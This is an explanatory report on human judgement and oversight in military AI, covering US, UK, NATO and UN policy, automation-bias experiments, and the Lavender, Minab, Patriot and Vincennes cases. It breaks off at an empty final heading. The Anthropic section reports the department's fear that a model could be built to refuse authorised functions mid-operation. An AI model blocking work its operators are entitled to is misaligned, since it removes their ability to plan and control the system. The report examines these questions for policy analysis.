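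The board's power to waive non-statutory requirements might apply to Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute. The directive's own waiver clause covers only the senior reviews and gives the decision to the deputy secretary. If the board's power covered the whole directive, the board could waive more than that clause allows. It could not waive requirements set by statute, which gives Congress a practical reason to write rules on human judgement into law.

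### Whether a developer may restrict military use

The "any lawful use" terms brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was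 a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

A developer has some good reasons to restrict use. It trained the model and may know its failures better than a buyer does, especially when the buyer wants the newest version within weeks. A prohibition on selecting human targets is also set in advance, so tired operators don't have to enforce it case by case. Amodei said he was concerned that the military could use Anthropic's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In court, Anthropic argued that the department's designation was arbitrary, exceeded its authority and violated the constitution.

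The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The argument for this is that commanders and elected officials, not company executives, answer for the use of force. A contractual ban can also be hard to apply in the field. For example, if drones arrive to find that a tank formation has scattered, their commander would not want to argue with the supplier's lawyers about whether the weapons still count as semi-autonomous. The department worried more about the software itself. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised.

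Before signing a contract, a buyer can read a clause that forbids a use, weigh it against the price and choose another supplier. A hidden ability to stop that use is different, because the buyer cannot plan around a model that may refuse during an operation. The two overlap, since a developer can train a model to decline whatever its contract prohibits, and the buyer may be unable to tell from outside how firmly the model will do so. An agreed test of the model's behaviour, repeated with each update, would address that risk without settling who should make the final decision on use.

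The courts have reached different conclusions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the department's designation of Anthropic under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. In August a federal judge in California had found a separate designation unlawful. She ruled that the department had punished the company for criticising its views on AI use, Huamani reports. The cases concern different legal powers, so the Washington decision did not overturn the Californian one. On the day of the September ruling, Anthropic was considering further review, and the department could continue removing Claude from its systems. Neither ruling settles whether developers may restrict military use by contract.

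### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump made the department's position government policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence and intelligence agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system their personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, and exceptions can last no longer than a year.

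The rule on modifications helps testers as well as commanders. If a supplier replaces the model behind the image tool without notice, last month's test results no longer describe the tool that operators are using. The rule against disabling a system is harder to assess because it protects a unit from losing its software during an operation, but also removes a way to stop a model quickly if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault before the government does. Agencies would need their own way to stop a model quickly.

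The memorandum orders both faster adoption and rigorous testing. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". They must also assure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and put in place rigorous measures, including test and evaluation. The memorandum does not explain which instruction takes priority when testing would delay a model. Hegseth had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and he and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods. The revised weapons policy was therefore due a month before the test methods that programmes would need to carry it out.

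The memorandum usefully defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which for the image tool would mean snow. It defines controllability loosely, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A unit that learned of mistaken strikes afterwards and reported them to the engineers could arguably satisfy this, although nobody had a chance to stop the strikes. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears only in a complaint about competitors who neglect it. Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible, at every level of command.

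The instructions to Hegseth for the new version of the directive mention the chain of command and "operational authorities", but do not require him to keep, strengthen or drop the rule on appropriate judgement. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning in the letter that weaker safeguards risked "friendly fire and civilian harm". The letter predates any new text and is not evidence of what Hegseth intended to change.

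The update was still pending in July 2026, when Just Security urged the department to tighten the definitions and change little else in the directive. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December there was no public report of a new version. The 2023 text therefore still appears to be in force, though the department has not publicly confirmed this. A programme manager should check its status before relying on any clause.

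Hegseth and his successors must also review the directive every year. According to CSIS, this is its first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could keep the definitions current as the technology changes, but a weapon that takes four years to develop could face different rules at its first and second senior reviews.

### What Congress proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put limits of this kind into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Its version of the annual defence bill contained provisions on human supervision, means of intervention, record-keeping and a repository of AI incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision intended to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

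These provisions would serve different purposes. An operator who can supervise a drone but not intervene cannot stop it from striking a bus. Records let investigators determine which version of the model nominated the bus as a target, what the operator saw and how long the operator took. A shared incident repository would let other units learn from the mistake. If one brigade finds that the image tool fails in snow, a brigade in another country could restrict its use before winter. Directive 3000.09 already requires auditable technology and data collection after operational tests, but it covers only weapons and does not create a shared incident repository.

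Critics wanted Congress to go further. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the senators' steps but found important gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on its bill of 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. In the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing have no section headed human judgement or AI incidents. They do have sections on a repository for test and evaluation, autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and standards for networked autonomous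 weapons against small drones. The repository would be useful, but it would hold test results and not record what went wrong in operations.

Despite the missing headings, negotiators may have kept the Senate's provisions by moving them to a later title or placing them in a section with a broader name. It is therefore unclear which of the provisions on supervision, intervention, records and incidents survived. The compromise text was still a bill on 8 December and is not binding until it becomes law.

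### Britain, NATO and the Geneva talks

Britain's equivalent phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. A person may provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. In November 2024 the ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which turns the policy's ethical principles into directions for ministry staff.

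JSP 936 has a wider scope than the American directive. It covers AI across British defence, so the image tool would fall under it even without a weapon attached. It also applies throughout a system's lifecycle and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI. But "context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate levels", because somebody still has to study the context and write down how much involvement it calls for. "Involvement" is also a weaker word than "judgement", since a person can be involved just by clicking a button. British programmes can use the NATO research team's six dimensions of control to assess whether a person's involvement is meaningful.

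In 2021 NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle on responsibility calls for appropriate levels of judgement and care, almost the same wording as in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Governability includes appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general, including weapons. They are a political commitment, and each ally has to turn them into rules for its own forces.

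Governments are now trying to agree on rules that would apply beyond groups of allies. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations, a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a report in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

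Treaty drafters will face the difficulty of defining the human judgement they require, which American and British officials have left to individual programmes. A treaty that requires "appropriate" human judgement may attract many signatures because each government can interpret it in its own way. Requiring a person to approve every target would be clearer, but it would prohibit defensive weapons that several of those governments already use. A treaty that covers only autonomous weapons would also leave out decision-support systems that nominate targets for people to approve.

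| Text | What it requires | Stage | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels" of human judgement; senior approval for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Design, testing, before development, before fielding and after substantial changes | Binds the US defence department; the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Faster deployment and "any lawful use" contract terms | Buying and fielding | Binds the US defence department as policy |
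| June 2026 memorandum | Faster adoption, rigorous testing, controllable systems and an update of Directive 3000.09 | Buying, testing and use | Binds US national security agencies; gives nobody a right to sue |
| Senate committee's provisions (June 2026) | Supervision, means of intervention, records and an incident repository | Design, use and investigation afterwards | No; a committee's proposal |
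| Compromise defence bill (December 2026) | No section headed human judgement or AI incidents in the titles on procurement and research; survival elsewhere not established | Not established | Not unless it becomes law |
| JSP 936 (2024) | AI that follows the ministry's ethical principles, with context-appropriate human involvement in weapons | Whole lifecycle | Binds the British defence ministry as policy |
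| NATO principles (2021) | Appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility and the ability to deactivate a system | Development and use | Political commitment only |
| Geneva decision (November 2026) | A draft of international rules within two years | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

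## Human approval of individual recommendations

The easiest way for a programme to show "appropriate" human judgement is to point to a person who approves each recommendation. The number of errors that person stops depends on what they can find out before approving, and on how people behave after a machine gives them an answer.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose the image tool nominates a vehicle parked in a walled yard. The operator sees a tight crop of the image, the label "military vehicle", a score of 0.9 and a map reference. All of this comes from the tool, so the operator won't be able to spot a mistake from it unless the crop clearly shows something else, such as a bus. Any further check takes time. The times below are invented.

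| What the operator does | What it might reveal | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the label and looks at the crop | An obvious bus | 10 |
| Zooms out to the whole image | A clinic next door | 20 |
| Opens an image from another day | The vehicle parks there every weekday | 40 |
| Looks up the site and the date of its file | Nobody has updated the file for six years | 40 |
| Searches the list of protected sites | A school on the same plot | 30 |
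| Asks another unit for a radar track | The vehicle came from a bus depot | 300 or more |

When the queue holds 600 nominations, the operator has 144 seconds for each, just enough for the first five checks, which take 140 seconds. When it holds 2,400, the operator has 36 seconds for each and can do only the first two checks, both of which rely on the picture that the tool may already have misread. In either case, the operator doesn't have time to check the radar track, the only evidence here from another kind of sensor.

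*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that users should cross-check the machine's output, know its tested limits and have time to deliberate. Otherwise, he said, they risk becoming a "rubber stamp". Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, added that what the machine recommends also matters. When software detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through people who can catch errors, but there is much less of this human checking when software selects actions.

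An operator who rejects a nomination has to write a reason, and may also be blamed if the vehicle later fires on friendly troops, because the log records who rejected it. An operator who mistakes a bus for a target and accepts it runs less risk, because the mistake may never be discovered and the commander who ordered the strike shares any blame. A commander can reduce this imbalance by auditing a sample of accepted nominations as well as the rejected ones.

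### How often people follow wrong advice

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that should lead them to reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a large early experiment on this bias using a military task. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they saw a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers had chosen at random whether each suggestion was right or wrong.

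Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge of AI may trust it without knowing its limits.

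Switching measures how much people relied on advice, and in this experiment relying on it was often reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking a suggestion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide better evidence on soldiers in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The denominators include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after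 adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

The result is encouraging, but checking the advice was easier in the experiment than it would be in a targeting cell. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the image tool's operator sees the label first. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets never got used to reliable advice. Each cadet also judged only ten aircraft, rather than working a full shift.

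Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as civilians, and treat this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is probably too high, because it counts everyone who didn't change their answer. The 516 trials analysed for cadets are about as many as there would be if every easy round with AI advice were included. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer when the AI agreed would have been counted as rejecting good advice.

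Experienced professionals can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated, so the size of the drop may not carry over to clinics. The order of events still resembles military use, in which operators see a tool work well before they see its mistakes.

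Doctors also miss many errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. They caught omissions about as often as false statements. The 30% catch rate assumed for the image tool is therefore not unusually pessimistic, although no public experiment has measured that rate for analysts reviewing targets on shift.

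### Whether a person and an AI do better together

An approval step can catch some errors and still make the overall result worse, because reviewers also overrule correct recommendations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

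The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same screen and the same AI accuracy of 73%. People sorting photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

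Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) updated the comparison with 420 papers on generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, and the human audits of the agents' work were small. Still, the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

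For the image tool, it therefore matters how accurate analysts are compared with the model. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven, the US military's main AI targeting software, identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. With that gap, an analyst's review should improve accuracy. Newer models may have narrowed or reversed the gap, at least in good weather, so using the same approval step in all conditions could improve accuracy in snow but reduce it in a summer desert.

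Even if human approval lowers average accuracy, that is not a sufficient reason to remove the person, because accuracy scores, like the error formula, do not measure how serious each mistake is or whether an attack is lawful. Davison gave the example of software that detects the shape of a tank. Detecting the shape is not a judgement that attacking the tank at that moment is lawful.

### When errors become rare

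The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases. A good system would err far less often, and, as described earlier, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which target rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a 2017 paper, gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is probably not the only reason working screeners miss things.

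Caruso and colleagues estimated that people's threshold for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average. In their data, each extra percentage point of difference in target frequency was associated with a further shift of 0.054. The redesign that cuts the image tool's errors from 10% to 6% would therefore add roughly 0.2, which is small compared with the full effect. Cutting errors from 50% to 2% would add much more, but few programmes would field a tool with a 50% error rate.

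Most of this research concerns people searching pictures for objects, and people reviewing a machine's answers may behave differently. When people sort items one at a time without being told whether they were right, their threshold can move the other way, so that they count more of the doubtful items as members of the rare category. An operator who seldom sees a real error and never learns the outcome might therefore start rejecting genuine military vehicles that look slightly odd. In some search tasks without feedback, researchers found no reliable shift in either direction. A programme can't infer the size of the effect from published averages and would have to measure it on its own operators.

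### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval had become nominal concerns Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported it in April 2024 for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred cases and found that the system was wrong in about 10% of them.

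The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, write that the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

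The 10% is the system's error rate before review. Neither side has published how many of those errors officers caught, and nobody outside the army knows. If the officers described the check accurately, its length made little difference, because confirming that a target was male could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake but not that a man was a civilian. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had already largely determined the error rate when they chose the confidence level.

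### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian authorities reported at least 175. Reuters (2026) reported in March that an internal US investigation had found that American forces were probably responsible.

The evidence for how the error arose is fairly strong. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times account of the preliminary findings, as summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). People familiar with the targeting gave a similar explanation in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer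 (2026), which described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

Central Command also reportedly used Maven heavily in the campaign. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that the software got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

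Whether AI contributed to this strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably a common human one. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in the unreleased review, also listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor. The headline blames AI, but the text also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts.

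The officials' statement and Bloomberg's report can both be true. If the intelligence database still listed the school as part of the base, Maven could have recommended the site without any fault in its model. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely under US procedures, but a human decision doesn't show what information the person saw or how long they had to decide.

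*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored the targeting platform's repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. If these accounts are right, reviewers could have seen the error from evidence in the system, but the process let them go ahead without dealing with it.

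Only the full inquiry could settle most of this. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command has held it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that on 13 July members of Congress demanded its release. It was still unpublished in late October.

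### Which remedies have measured effects

Planting known errors in the queue has some of the best experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When 50 extra displays that always contained a T were mixed in, and students were told afterwards whether they had found it, they found significantly more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners.

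The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target that the researchers had planted. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and planting one letter did little to help them find the other. Planted buses might therefore help operators catch buses but not ambulances, and planting either would not prompt anyone to check the date of an intelligence file. Adding planted items at the same rate would also lengthen the image tool's queue from 600 items to 720 and cut the time for each from 2.4 minutes to 2. The software would have to remove every planted nomination before it reached a commander.

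Evidence that a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two readers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Two reviewers who work through the same queue also get used to the same low rate of errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that this can lead them to make the same mistakes, much as relying on the same file does.

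Slowing people down has done little on its own. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including forced slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Other researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had missed, and that didn't help either. The minimum review time suggested earlier to stop operators skimping is therefore weak if it only locks the button for two minutes. It should work better if the operator has something to do in that time, such as opening another day's image, though these experiments did not test that.

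When researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A unit could still use the first step by asking an operator to pick the five most doubtful of 50 nominations and sending those for a longer check, preferably by someone with other evidence.

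Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer. Their 2026 update found that explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but that analysis was exploratory, and other features of the experiments may account for the difference. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The label made almost no difference to comparable civilians. The cadets evidently took the test claims seriously, but this did not show that they made better decisions, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label. If a programme overstates how well it has tested a tool, it may mislead trained officers most.

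Training plausibly helps, but this is unproven. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they also differed from the civilians in many other ways and took the survey three years later. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI, though a survey taken at one time cannot show how a person's reliance changes as they learn. Simple warnings have a modest measured effect on awareness of errors, but noticing that a tool makes mistakes is easier than rejecting the recommendations that are wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of the others.

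Independent evidence is the remedy most clearly needed in the Minab case, but its effect has been measured directly the least. The aircraft experiments came close to measuring it, since participants formed their own view before they saw any advice, but there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automated cross-check against public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The benefit depends on which sources the AI consults, because a check against a database that lists a school as part of a naval base would approve the target again.

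## Human supervision with the power to stop a system

A supervisor on the loop has to intervene to stop a mistaken action, whereas an operator who must approve each action can stop it by doing nothing. If the supervisor is slow, distracted or unsure, the system acts just as if they had checked the action and agreed. Air defence crews accept that risk because some threats arrive faster than anyone could approve a response.

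### Five steps in twenty seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, closing at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 50 seconds. If the defensive system needs 30 of those to track the missile, launch an interceptor and reach it, 20 seconds remain for human judgement. Supervision works only if five things happen in that time, in this order:

1. The supervisor notices that the system is about to fire.
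2. The supervisor diagnoses what it is about to fire at, which could be a friendly aircraft.
3. The supervisor decides whether to stop it.
4. The supervisor intervenes, using the right control.
5. The intervention takes effect before the interceptor launches.

If noticing takes 5 seconds, working the control 3 and the system's response 2, only 10 are left for diagnosis and decision.

The supervisor's time is the detection distance divided by the closing speed, minus the time the system needs. Because the system's time is fixed, a small change in distance or speed can greatly change the supervisor's. If haze or clutter delays detection until 12 km, the total falls from 50 seconds to 40, but the supervisor's time falls from 20 seconds to 10. Against a missile flying at 500 metres per second, the supervisor has no time. If engineers cut the system's time from 30 seconds to 20, the supervisor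 gets 30 seconds instead of 20, provided the programme doesn't use the saving to fire sooner.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

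The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it descended, its flight path matched the software's profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

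The British inquiry found other causes that the crew could not have corrected in that minute. The missile profile was very broad because programmers had based it on many types of missile from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

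Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they wanted a second look before any launch but left the engagement software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire once it was ready. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, writes that the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard failed at the fourth step because the same control both readied the launcher and allowed it to fire.

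Official investigators disagreed about how far to blame the crews. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and was not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this criticism to be hindsight, since both crews did what the army had trained them to do.

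The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a launch needs the 18% figure. A crew that has heard only how rarely the software errs will be far too confident in any given alarm.

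The army had received warnings, because the software had misclassified aircraft in earlier operational tests. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached operator training. Over two decades, engineers had gradually changed the crew's job from operating Patriot to supervising it, but the army still trained and assessed crews mainly on set drills. This left crews prone to automation bias in unfamiliar situations.

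The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. Progress was slow. The Army Research Laboratory found that crews preparing to test upgraded software in 2005 and 2006 completed the training events but did not meet their performance objectives. By 2017 the army had added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still saw similar incidents when tests departed from the script.

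More control from above also created a risk. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

### The Vincennes, where the data were right

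Supervisors can also trust their systems too little. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake to the one made with Patriot. During a gun battle with Iranian boats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, and killed all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, but the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

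The error began with an identification signal that one operator associated with Iranian F-14s, which may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport. Once the crew heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit it. Navy medical specialists called this "scenario fulfillment" and attributed it to stress and fatigue. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft's altitude was falling while the read-out at his station showed it rising. The senior air defence officer passed this on without looking at his own read-out. Another officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion.

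Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about half of that time, and his attention was mostly on the boats. He had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and his decision, about as long as the supervisor has in the missile example.

Aegis had displayed the aircraft's altitude correctly, but on a small read-out. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to look away to check it or rely on what they heard. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending. But he doubted that the false altitude report settled the captain's decision, because the aircraft was still heading towards the ship and had not answered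 warnings. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

Telling the Patriot crew to distrust the machine might have saved the Tornado, but the same instruction would have made matters worse on the Vincennes. Both crews needed a quick way to check the label on a track against other evidence. Designers have to build this check into the system, because nobody can put one together in the last 20 seconds. The Patriot crew needed a link to units with a wider view of the airspace, and the Vincennes crew needed an altitude trend beside the word "F-14".

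### Staying alert when nothing happens

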